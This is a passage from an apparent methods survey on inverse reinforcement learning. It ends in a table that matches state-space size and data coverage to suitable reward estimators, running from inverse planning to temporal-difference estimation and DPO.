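The choice of method depends most on the intended use. The logarithm of the estimated policy is enough to compare policies in an unchanged environment, but predictions under new dynamics require a reward with defensible restrictions and a model of the new transitions.

A large record can still have poor coverage, as the Google Maps trips show. Rawat and Rust report a related weakness of generative adversarial imitation and IQ-Learn, which leave the Q-function undetermined in situations the expert never visits. Features can extend a reward to such situations, but the extension then depends on the features, not the data.

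The table assumes that people correctly predict their own later behaviour; otherwise the analyst needs full inverse planning.

| Problem | Data and coverage | Suitable estimator | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand states, few reward parameters | Few visits to most states | Full inverse planning with policy iteration | Predicting responses to new rewards or dynamics |
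| Up to a few thousand states, known features | Many visits to most states | Two-step estimator, with a second round if possible | The same |
| Too many states for matrix inversion, neural-network reward | Many visits to most states | Unnested fixed point estimator | The same, if the reward is unique |
| Continuous states, known features | Large record of successive states and actions | Temporal-difference estimation | Predicting responses to new rewards; new dynamics need a transition model |
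| Continuous states, unknown features | Large record in which the anchor action is common | GenPQR or GLADIUS | The same, if the anchor's reward is right |
| Road network with many destinations | Millions of trips, few per destination | Receding-horizon planning | Recommending routes to any destination |
| Responses to prompts | Comparisons of whole responses | DPO | Ranking or improving responses to the same prompt |
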